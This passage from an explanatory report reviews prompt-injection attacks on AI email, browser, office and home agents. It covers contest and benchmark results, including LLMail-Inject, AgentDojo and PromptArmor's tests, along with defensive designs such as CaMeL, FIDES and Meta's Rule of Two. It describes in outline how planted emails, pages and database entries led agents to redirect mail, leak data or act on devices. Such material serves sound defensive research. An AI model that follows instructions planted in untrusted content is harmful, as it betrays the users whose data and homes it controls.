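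The number of attempts varied widely between teams. For the judge, the average was 506 and the standard deviation was 948, so some teams must have tried far more than 506 times while others got through quickly. A real attacker targeting a stranger's inbox would not usually find out which step had failed, but they could practise on their own account, as Radware's researchers did with ShadowLeak.

Spotlighting is probably much less effective on Phi-3 than it appears. Almost every attack failed when Phi-3 had more than two emails to read, but the researchers suspect that the model could not process the marked text properly, which would also stop it from following malicious instructions in the emails.

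GPT-4o-mini was hardest to attack when it read only two emails. This suggests that summarising a long inbox is riskier than summarising a short one, but the attacker's email was also in a different position, which may explain part of the difference.

In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on. This is encouraging, but the phase lasted only five weeks and used only the first two set-ups. The organisers also made six changes at once, so they can't tell which helped. The attacks improved too. The original text classifier detected 60% of the first-phase emails in the rerun but only 42% of the second-phase emails.

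The contest shows less about how much these defences would inconvenience an ordinary user. The organisers tuned the classifiers to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails. At a rate just below that, a busy user's daily summary would regularly leave out genuine messages. The detectors raised no false alarms in the rerun, but the researchers had invented the harmless emails used in that test. Abdelnabi and colleagues doubt that a classifier can separate attacks from ordinary messages by their wording, because real work email is full of requests. They suggest that a defence should also check whom an instruction addresses and whether the user asked for the action.

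### AgentDojo and fixed lists of attacks

AgentDojo, released by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, is an older shared benchmark for this problem. It gives an agent simulated tasks with a variety of tools and injects instructions into the material the agent reads. The attacks come from fixed templates and are much the same for every model, which makes scores easy to produce and compare.

A model trained on attacks that resemble a benchmark's templates can get an excellent score and still obey an instruction written in a different style. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, succeeded less than 5% of the time on AgentDojo. When Abdelnabi and colleagues gave it emails from their contest, the rate was 32%. For GPT-5, the rate was at most 0.2% on a group of agent benchmarks and 22.8% on the contest emails, even with its reasoning set to high. Nobody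 had adapted the emails to either model.

A contest finds weaknesses that a fixed list of attacks misses, because the attackers adapt to the defence. If a classifier catches one style of email, hundreds of people try others, and those who succeed show the organisers attacks that nobody had thought to list. Prizes for the harder challenges encouraged participants to continue after the obvious approaches had failed. Template attacks tend to be easy to recognise, but many of the contest emails read like ordinary messages from a colleague.

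Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, similarly found that many published defences did much worse under adaptive attack.

Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare defences, including CaMeL, a design that enforces limits outside the model. But leading models now resist AgentDojo's standard attacks so well that the results no longer clearly distinguish them. Several newer tests have partly replaced AgentDojo. LLMail-Inject has a much larger and more varied set of attacks on email assistants, Anthropic reports results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and PromptArmor, another security firm, has built a benchmark based on office work.

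The contest emails also have some use beyond email. The researchers had a language model rewrite successful ones to delete calendar events instead, and 45% of the rewritten attacks worked on GPT-4o. But now that the emails are public, they are a fixed list too. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend them as training material, and once developers use them that way, a good score on LLMail-Inject will mean less.

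### Speech and screens in the home

A home assistant with a camera and a microphone picks up many sounds and images that nobody meant as a command, such as a television programme or a conversation between guests. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could tell this material from a genuine request. The paper is a small pilot benchmark, although its subtitle describes it as a defence, and the researchers have not built the system they recommend.

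Researchers acted out 19 scenarios in a home with a real smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television, then showed the recordings to the models. Each model also received a proposed action, such as switching off a light or calling a contact, and had to decide whether to carry it out, block it or ask the user. The models did not operate any devices.

Two scenarios were still images with no proposed action, so the scores cover the other 17. In 14 of these, the assistant should not have acted without asking. Of the other three, two were genuine commands and one involved a person who had really fallen.

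| System | Wrong actions, out of 14 | Correct actions, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 14 | 3 |
| Vision model | 0 or 1, depending on the prompt | 0 |
| Vision model with a transcript of the speech | 4 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model | 0 or 1, depending on the prompt | 0 |
| Three copies of a model voting | 1 | 0 |
| Specialist models working together | 0 | 0 |
| A judge choosing between two models | 1 | 1 |

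The low numbers of wrong actions are less reassuring given how the models handled genuine requests. The vision model blocked all three genuine requests. The audio-visual model asked the user in 82% to 100% of all cases, and it changed its decision in 16 of the 17 scenarios when the researchers repeated the test. Every model-based system failed to raise the alarm for the fall. Asking for confirmation is sensible for a doubtful request about a lamp, but someone injured on the floor may be unable to answer.

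Overall accuracy would have hidden this problem. The specialist models blocked everything and still scored 82%, because blocking was correct in 14 of the 17 cases.

The detectors' results are less informative than they look, because Zhang and colleagues wrote down what a conventional detector would do instead of running one. They always recorded that it would act, since every scenario contained something that could set it off.

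This undermines the paper's most optimistic figure. The researchers calculate that a perfect router, which always made the right choice between the detectors and the vision model, would be right 94% of the time. But one of those options always acts and the other almost never does, so choosing correctly between them amounts to solving the original problem of whether to act. The idea behind the router is still reasonable for falls, because a physical sensor could detect the impact and a model could then check for a false alarm.

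The test is also too small to show how safe any of these models would be. A model that wrongly acted in 19% of such situations would have about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes in 14 of them. Only three scenarios involve television or screen content that looks like a command, and seven involve speech meant for someone else. Most of the test therefore concerns accidents, with no attacker trying to find wording that works. Giving the vision model more frames of video didn't help it recognise the fall, and in one injection scenario the extra frames caused it to act when it should not have.

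### Results for the newest models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares 22 models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The planted attacks try to steal data, install ransomware or make unauthorised changes. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of tests on Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% on Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% on GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% on Claude Fable 5.2. Grok 4.5 had the highest rate, at 91.4%. PromptArmor did not test GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which could do better or worse.

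All the published percentages fit a total of 210 runs for each model, so PromptArmor probably ran 42 cases five times each. If so, attacks worked in five runs on Gemini 4 Carbon and 21 on Fable 5.2. The gap between those two models is larger than their margins of error, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 is not. The real margins are wider if the five runs of a case tend to give the same result.

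PromptArmor sells AI security and advertises the benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading companies' models. It has therefore chosen attacks that work, so the percentages do not estimate how often an ordinary office task would go wrong.

Anthropic's own results are more favorable. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before 5.2, describes the underlying model as the company's most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the card that 2.64% of attacks succeeded when the model acted as a browser agent, and none succeeded with a protection called auto mode switched on.

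Fable 5.1's safety classifiers hand some requests to an older model. Of the 29 successful browser attacks, 21 were on these fallback models, usually Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding tests, every successful attack was on a fallback model. A user who has chosen the newest model may therefore be exposed to an older model's weaknesses for part of a task. Mowshowitz suggests letting users choose to have the task fail instead, or at least falling back to the more robust Opus 5.

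The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios. It also reports that attackers who had 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time.

| Model | What the agent was doing | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Office tasks | Probably 5 runs per case | Not listed with the scores | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
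| Gemini 4 Argon | Office tasks | Probably 5 runs per case | Not listed with the scores | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Office tasks | Probably 5 runs per case | Not listed with the scores | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Office tasks | Probably 5 runs per case | Not listed with the scores | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Using a browser | About 1,100 in total, judging by the 29 successes | Auto mode off | 2.64% |
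| Claude Fable 5.1 | Using a browser | Not given | Auto mode on | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | Not given | 2.0% |

PromptArmor also tested Opus 5, and its attacks succeeded 10.0% of the time. That is five times the rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, even though Gray Swan's attackers had 15 attempts. The difference must come largely from the tasks and the attacks, so it would be a mistake to rank two companies' models by comparing a score from one test with a score from the other.

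A single system card can support different conclusions. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outside researchers read the same card and found the model and its safeguards less effective at blocking prompt injection. Both could be true if the model improved on one test and got worse on another.

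Mowshowitz concludes that it is now safe in practice to assume an agent will not fall for an injection, although he warns that this could change at any time. The browser results give his view some support, but PromptArmor's 10.0% result for the newer Fable 5.2 suggests that his view is too optimistic for an agent with access to a company's files.

### How to read a success rate

The risk of a rogue action depends on both the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A rogue action that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. At a 0.1% success rate, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts to reach about the same chance.

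By the same formula, a modest improvement gives little protection against a persistent attacker. At a success rate of 10%, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts. At 2.4%, this takes 29 attempts, which is still an easy number of emails to send.

However, real attempts are not independent, so the true chance can be lower or higher than the formula gives. It is lower when the same obstacle stops every attempt. If an assistant always asks before sending email and its user always refuses, repeated malicious emails will all fail for the same reason. A provider may also notice the earlier attempts and block the sender.

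VentureBeat gives figures for Claude Opus 4.6 that show this effect. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Eight independent attempts at that rate would have reached 79%, but the measured rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts. Some tasks were probably easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so most of the extra attempts were on tasks where nothing worked. With safeguards on, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without safeguards, so the kind of tool made more difference than the safeguards.

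The chance is higher than the formula gives when attackers learn from their failures. The contest participants found out which step had failed and changed the next attempt, so later attempts had a better chance. A low success rate on first attempts is therefore a poor guide to what a determined attacker could eventually do.

Attempts on different people are not independent either if the attacker sends them all the same email. Suppose 1% of malicious emails work, and one goes to 10,000 people who use the same assistant. If each user's result were independent, about 100 people would become victims. But if the email works on either everyone or no one, there would usually be no victims, and about one time in 100 there would be 10,000. The average is the same in both cases, but the second is much harder for a provider to deal with, because nothing seems wrong until an attack works on everyone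 at once.

The 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 is good evidence that attacks like those tested rarely work, but it can't rule out a rate that would matter to a company with thousands of employees. If the true rate were 2.3%, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still find no successes about one time in 20.

Some attacks would not show up in these rates no matter how many attempts the testers allowed. Chu found that none of the benchmarks in a survey running to April 2026 tested attacks that build up across sessions. In LLMail-Inject, for example, nothing carried over between submissions, so an email that planted a false memory in March for the assistant to act on in May would have counted as a failed attack.

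## Designs that limit what untrusted text can cause

Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even catching 99% of injections is "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers look for the other 1%. Some researchers therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions in untrusted text, and design the software around it to limit the harm. The best-known such design is CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025.

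### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, one language model can use tools but never reads untrusted content, and another reads untrusted content but has no tools. The CaMeL paper describes a weakness in this design. If the user wants a document sent to an address that appears in some meeting notes, the second model has to find the address, and injected text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The first model then sends the document there, even though it never read the injected text.

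CaMeL closes the hole by keeping track of where each piece of data came from:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files. It writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted content, such as a name or a summary, the interpreter hands the content to a quarantined model. This model can only return a value, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the planning model.
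4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy for that tool. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe a policy as a Python function that examines the requested action and its tags, then allows or denies it. The system can also ask the user to approve a doubtful action.

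The tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. Hardy's capability tied permission to a particular file, and CaMeL's ties it to a particular piece of data.

### Sending a summary to Bob

Suppose a user says "send the meeting summary to Bob", and a stranger has emailed the user asking for it to go to someone else.

The planning model writes a plan to find the messages about the meeting, have the quarantined model summarise them, look up Bob in the user's contacts and send him the summary. The interpreter then fetches the messages, including the stranger's. The stranger's message may well corrupt the summary, but the quarantined model can only return text. The plan contains one outgoing email, addressed to Bob, and nothing in the inbox can add another. Step 1 blocks the attack because the planning model sets the actions before the interpreter fetches any messages.

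If Bob isn't in the contacts, the plan might take his address from a recent message instead. The stranger's email could then make the quarantined model return the wrong address for the plan to use. Step 5 blocks this because the address carries a tag showing that it came from an email, and the policy for sending mail accepts only trusted recipients. The interpreter therefore stops and asks the user.

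The user would get the same question if the address really were Bob's new one, because the policy can check where the address came from but not whether it is right.

### A door that no email can open

Suppose the assistant also controls a smart lock, and a policy blocks it from unlocking the door if that action depends in any way on an email.

| The user's request | What a stranger's email attempts | Result |
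|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's email | To have the door opened | The door stays shut, because the plan has no unlocking step (step 1) |
| Unlock the door if the cleaner has emailed to say she is outside | To pass as the cleaner's message | The policy refuses, because the unlocking depends on an email (step 5) |
| Summarise today's email, then unlock the door | To have the door opened | The door opens, but only because the user asked |

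The calendar attack on Gemini would fail in the same way as the first request. A question about the calendar would produce a plan with no device command. When the user then said thank you, the event's text still wouldn't have reached the planning model, if the developer also kept the displayed answer out of that model's input.

This protection can also block legitimate requests. Even if the cleaner had sent the email, the policy would stop the assistant from unlocking the door, and the user would have to unlock it some other way.

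The rule also relies on accurate tags. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain that CaMeL takes account of a condition that leads to an action, as in the cleaner's case. But they found places where its software loses track of such influences, including a retry loop that runs outside the tracked part of the system. They built an alternative whose tracking rules have computer-checked proofs.

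### How many tasks still get done

An assistant that refuses risky actions also refuses some useful ones. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark, a figure from an early version.

Garby and colleagues later reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs (67%) with the policy checks off and 18 (38%) with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, completed runs fell from 34 to 18. Because there were only 16 tasks, the margins of error exceed 20 percentage points, but the drop was similar for both models. Both settings used CaMeL's two-model design, so the drop reflects the policy checks alone and doesn't show how CaMeL compares with an unprotected assistant.

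The policies stopped the attack in every run that finished, but CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks even with the policies off. Without them, one attack succeeded in 240 completed runs on GPT-5.2, and four in 382 on MiMo-v2.5. In about two-thirds of the test cases, the attack needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. On this benchmark, turning the policies on lost almost half of the completed tasks and stopped only those few remaining attacks. The policies would be more useful against an attacker who tried to change the details of a planned action, such as Bob's address.

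*SecureClaw* (2026) reports an even lower completion rate for CaMeL. In a full run of AgentDojo, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, which may have lowered its score.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) extended CaMeL to groups of agents. The extended version completed fewer tasks than agents without CaMeL, but the loss shrank as models improved and was modest for the strongest. However, they tested it without any security policies. Better models seem to lose fewer tasks to planning in advance, but there is less reason to expect them to recover tasks that a policy forbids.

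### Policies, delays and questions

Somebody has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, which the CaMeL researchers list as a limitation of their design. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that asks ordinary users to think about security policies, and hopes for well-chosen defaults. A default is easy to write for a lock, since few people want strangers' emails to open their door, but harder for email, since people write to new addresses all the time. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, warn that a large organisation with hundreds of tools would end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

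The second model also takes time. Tallam and Miller estimate that it could add more than ten seconds if it had to process ten emails separately, though they based this on response times for GPT-4, an old model. They suggest putting many items into one request, which would be faster but could let a malicious email influence how the model treated the other nine. Using a smaller model may be a better way to save time, because extracting an address is easier than writing a plan. Willison notes that such a model might run on the user's device, so the company that supplies the planning model would never see the emails.

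The third drawback is that users stop reading the assistant's questions when they have to answer too many. Tallam and Miller propose basing the questions on how risky the action is. The assistant could read a calendar freely, ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change something in the user's own account, and apply the full checks before sending an email or paying someone.

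CaMeL also checks each action only when the plan reaches it, so a policy may stop a long task after most of it is done. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before running it. Its model checker, a program that explores every path the plan could take, returns any path that breaks a rule so that the planning model can repair it. For example, a developer could require the user's approval before any unlocking step, whichever path the plan takes. CaMeLoT simplifies loops so that it can check every path, which means it may reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as the address an email contains, can be checked only when the plan runs.

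### What still gets through

CaMeL doesn't guarantee that a summary is true. In the example with Bob, the stranger can't change the recipient but might change a deadline in the summary. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about an assistant that sends the user's schedule to their boss. CaMeL also wouldn't stop the phishing emails that Barracuda found, because they only needed the assistant to describe a fraudulent message as genuine.

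Some requests depend on instructions in outside text, such as a request to pay a bill as described in a file. The agent Garby and colleagues built can make an exception for such a request and treat the file as trusted. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks came from the bill-payment case, where the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request and the agent followed it, as the user had asked. Without the exception, the agent blocked the attack but could not make the genuine payment either.

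Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL and two other systems left similar cases unsolved, and see these as a limit of the whole approach. That seems right, because a record of where an instruction came from can't show whether it is deceptive. The user could check the payee and the amount, but would then be doing part of the assistant's job.

This approach is harder to apply when an agent operates a computer through its screen. The planning model can't see in advance what will appear, so it has to prepare different steps for different situations. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a malicious page could steer the agent into steps written for another situation, letting the attacker choose among actions that were all in the plan. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of larger commercial models, given five attempts at each task.

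Peters-Gill and colleagues found another weakness in systems where agents give each other work. They ran three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database in which the researchers had planted an instruction. The second summarised the details and passed the summary to the third as part of a request. The third treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the details to an outsider. Gemini's orchestrator also passes text between agents, so this weakness matters for home assistants.

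Their repair sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the data keeps its tags. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with the repair. The researchers could still build an attack that worked when each agent had its own CaMeL.

### Microsoft's labels

CaMeL works best if the planning model can foresee every step. If a user says "do the tasks due today on my list", nobody can write the full plan before reading the list. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model work one step at a time.

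FIDES labels each piece of data by whether it is trusted (integrity) and who may read it (confidentiality). When the model reads several pieces of data, its context gets the strictest combination of their labels. Ordinary software checks the labels before each tool call.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* works through an example. Alex asks an agent to answer some unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains sales figures. Another, from Marco, comes from someone who has no right to see those figures yet. Alex and Priya may read the first email, and Alex and Marco the second. Anything based on both may go only to people who could read both:

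{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore can't send Marco a reply based on both emails without a review. If Priya had copied Marco in, the agent could send it without one. This example has no attacker, so the labels also catch some honest mistakes, such as sending a project's details to the wrong person named Mike.

Reading a single untrusted email could block the sensitive tools for the rest of the session. To avoid this, FIDES can hide the email from the main model and have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about it, such as whether it mentions a deadline. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, a reasoning model. With the policies off, its extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3%, and attacks worked on it as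 they did on the other designs.

If the user asks an assistant to summarize an email and then unlock a door, CaMeL can unlock the door because that action doesn't depend on the email. FIDES would refuse or ask the user first if the main model had read the email directly. FIDES's approach blocks more legitimate requests, but the developer doesn't have to trace how each word might have influenced the model.

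### Six patterns and the Rule of Two

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can give reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend agents that can do less. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action, and they describe six design patterns that apply this principle.

| Pattern | How it works | What outside text can still affect |
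|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model does |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading outside text | The details of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text for one that has them | The values it returns |
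| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Values in the program, unless a policy stops them |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Anything in the results, since the pattern targets direct injection |

An action selector would suit a voice assistant that only switches lights on and off, because the assistant just has to turn a spoken request into one of a few commands and has no reason to read the user's email. For an assistant that handles email and a calendar, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend planning first, using a dual LLM, or writing code in advance. They expect little loss of usefulness, because an email assistant should rarely need outside text to decide which actions to take. That expectation may be optimistic if the developer also restricts the details of each action, since many banking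 tasks failed under CaMeL's policies.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler still. In any one session, an agent that works without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta gives three ways to apply this to an email assistant. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

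The rule resembles the lethal trifecta but also covers actions that leak nothing. An assistant that reads the user's inbox and operates a lock has all three properties, because it reads strangers' emails, can see private data and can change something. A kitchen assistant that reads recipes on the web and operates an oven, with no access to private data, has all three only if the developer counts the oven as a sensitive system. Otherwise the rule would let text on a web page turn on the oven with nobody checking. Meta warns that an agent that follows the rule can still cause harm, for example by giving false information in an answer.

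### Google's refund agent

In August 2026, Google published *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), which demonstrates a direct injection against a support agent that calculates refunds and records them in a database. The attacker is a customer with a $149 order who types an instruction meant to obtain $10,000 and expose secret keys.

"Zero trust" here means the developer assumes someone can manipulate the model. Saboo and Dong put three controls outside the model. The agent signs every change to the database with its own key, code it writes runs in an isolated environment with no network connection, and a gateway applies fixed rules to requests and actions.

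The signature shows which agent made a change and whether someone altered it afterwards, but a manipulated agent could sign its own fraudulent refund, and only the gateway can stop that payment. In the demonstration, some of the gateway's rules only look for particular words and amounts, so a shop would need a check that looks up the order and compares the amounts.

Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, the refund agent doesn't track where data came from. It doesn't need to when the limit is a number, because a refund above the price of the order is wrong whoever asked for it. A home assistant could cap a boiler's temperature the same way. Unlocking a door has no such limit, because whether it should be unlocked depends on who asked.

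### Use in products

Google has built part of the idea into Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic" partly inspired by CaMeL and the dual LLM pattern. Google Cloud confirms that the critic works with Chrome auto browse, a feature that carries out tasks on websites.

Unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's planning model reads web pages, and the critic then examines each action the model proposes. The critic receives only a description of the action, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. But the critic is also a language model and may approve an action it shouldn't. Parker also describes separate lists of sites the agent may read and sites where it may click or type. The first release used one list for both.

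Microsoft released FIDES for developers in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that a developer can mark a tool so that it cannot run once untrusted content is in the context. Microsoft has also added experimental FIDES support to GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming agent, but not yet for all of its tools.

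If a developer forgets to label a data source, the Agent Framework treats it as trusted and public by default. This is risky because an assistant with an unlabelled inbox would appear protected while treating every email as safe. Microsoft is considering the opposite default.

These are signs of adoption, but nobody appears to have announced a consumer email or home assistant that uses the full CaMeL design.

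### Rules for an email assistant

Developers can use much of this without building CaMeL. They can start with least privilege, which means giving an assistant only the access its current task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining which actions it is allowed to take there.

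Most questions about an inbox only require reading. The developer can separate permission to read from permission to send, and turn on sending only when the user's own request calls for it. Software should make that decision before the assistant opens any messages, since instructions in an email could otherwise lead the assistant to request more access.

When the assistant sends something, software should take the address from the user's contacts, not from a model that has just read the inbox. This would stop a malicious email from redirecting the summary meant for Bob, but replies need more care because the attacker may be the legitimate recipient. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a malicious email could make the assistant search for other private information and hide it in the reply. To prevent this, the developer could let the assistant use only the conversation it is answering,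 or apply FIDES's rule about who may read each piece of data.

A fixed list of recipients also leaves the user's colleagues exposed, because an attacker might use the assistant to mislead one of them. An undo period would help, during which the assistant holds each message for a few minutes, shows the user the recipient and text, and offers a button to cancel. The user can't cancel a message after it is sent, so this works for routine mail when the user is around to see it. Messages to new addresses should wait for approval, however long that takes.

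### Rules for a home assistant

The simplest rule for a lock is that the assistant can't operate it while untrusted content is in the context. Software can enforce this by setting a marker, which the model can't remove, whenever the assistant reads an email, an invitation or a web page. To unlock the door, the user starts a new session with no untrusted content or uses the lock's own app.

If the assistant kept one long conversation going, this rule would mean that a user who asked about the calendar at breakfast could not control the lock by voice for the rest of the day. Short sessions would solve most of this problem. Any memory the assistant saves must also keep the marker, or an instruction from Monday's email could return in a clean session on Tuesday.

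An undo period suits some devices much better than others, so the rules could vary with the harm that an unwanted action might do:

| Action | Nothing from outside in the context | Outside text in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on a lamp | Do it | Do it, tell the user and offer to undo it |
| Start a boiler | Do it, within a temperature limit | Ask first |
| Turn on an oven | Ask if nobody seems to be home | Ask first, and refuse if nobody answers |
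| Open a window | Do it | Ask first |
| Unlock a door | Do it after checking who is asking | Refuse, and direct the user to a new session or the lock's app |

An assistant shouldn't unlock a door first and offer to undo it later, as it can when turning on a lamp, because relocking the door may come too late.

The developer still has to decide what counts as outside text. The software could trust an appointment the user typed, but not an invitation from someone else, and a shared family calendar may contain both. If the software can't tell them apart, it should treat the whole calendar as untrusted.
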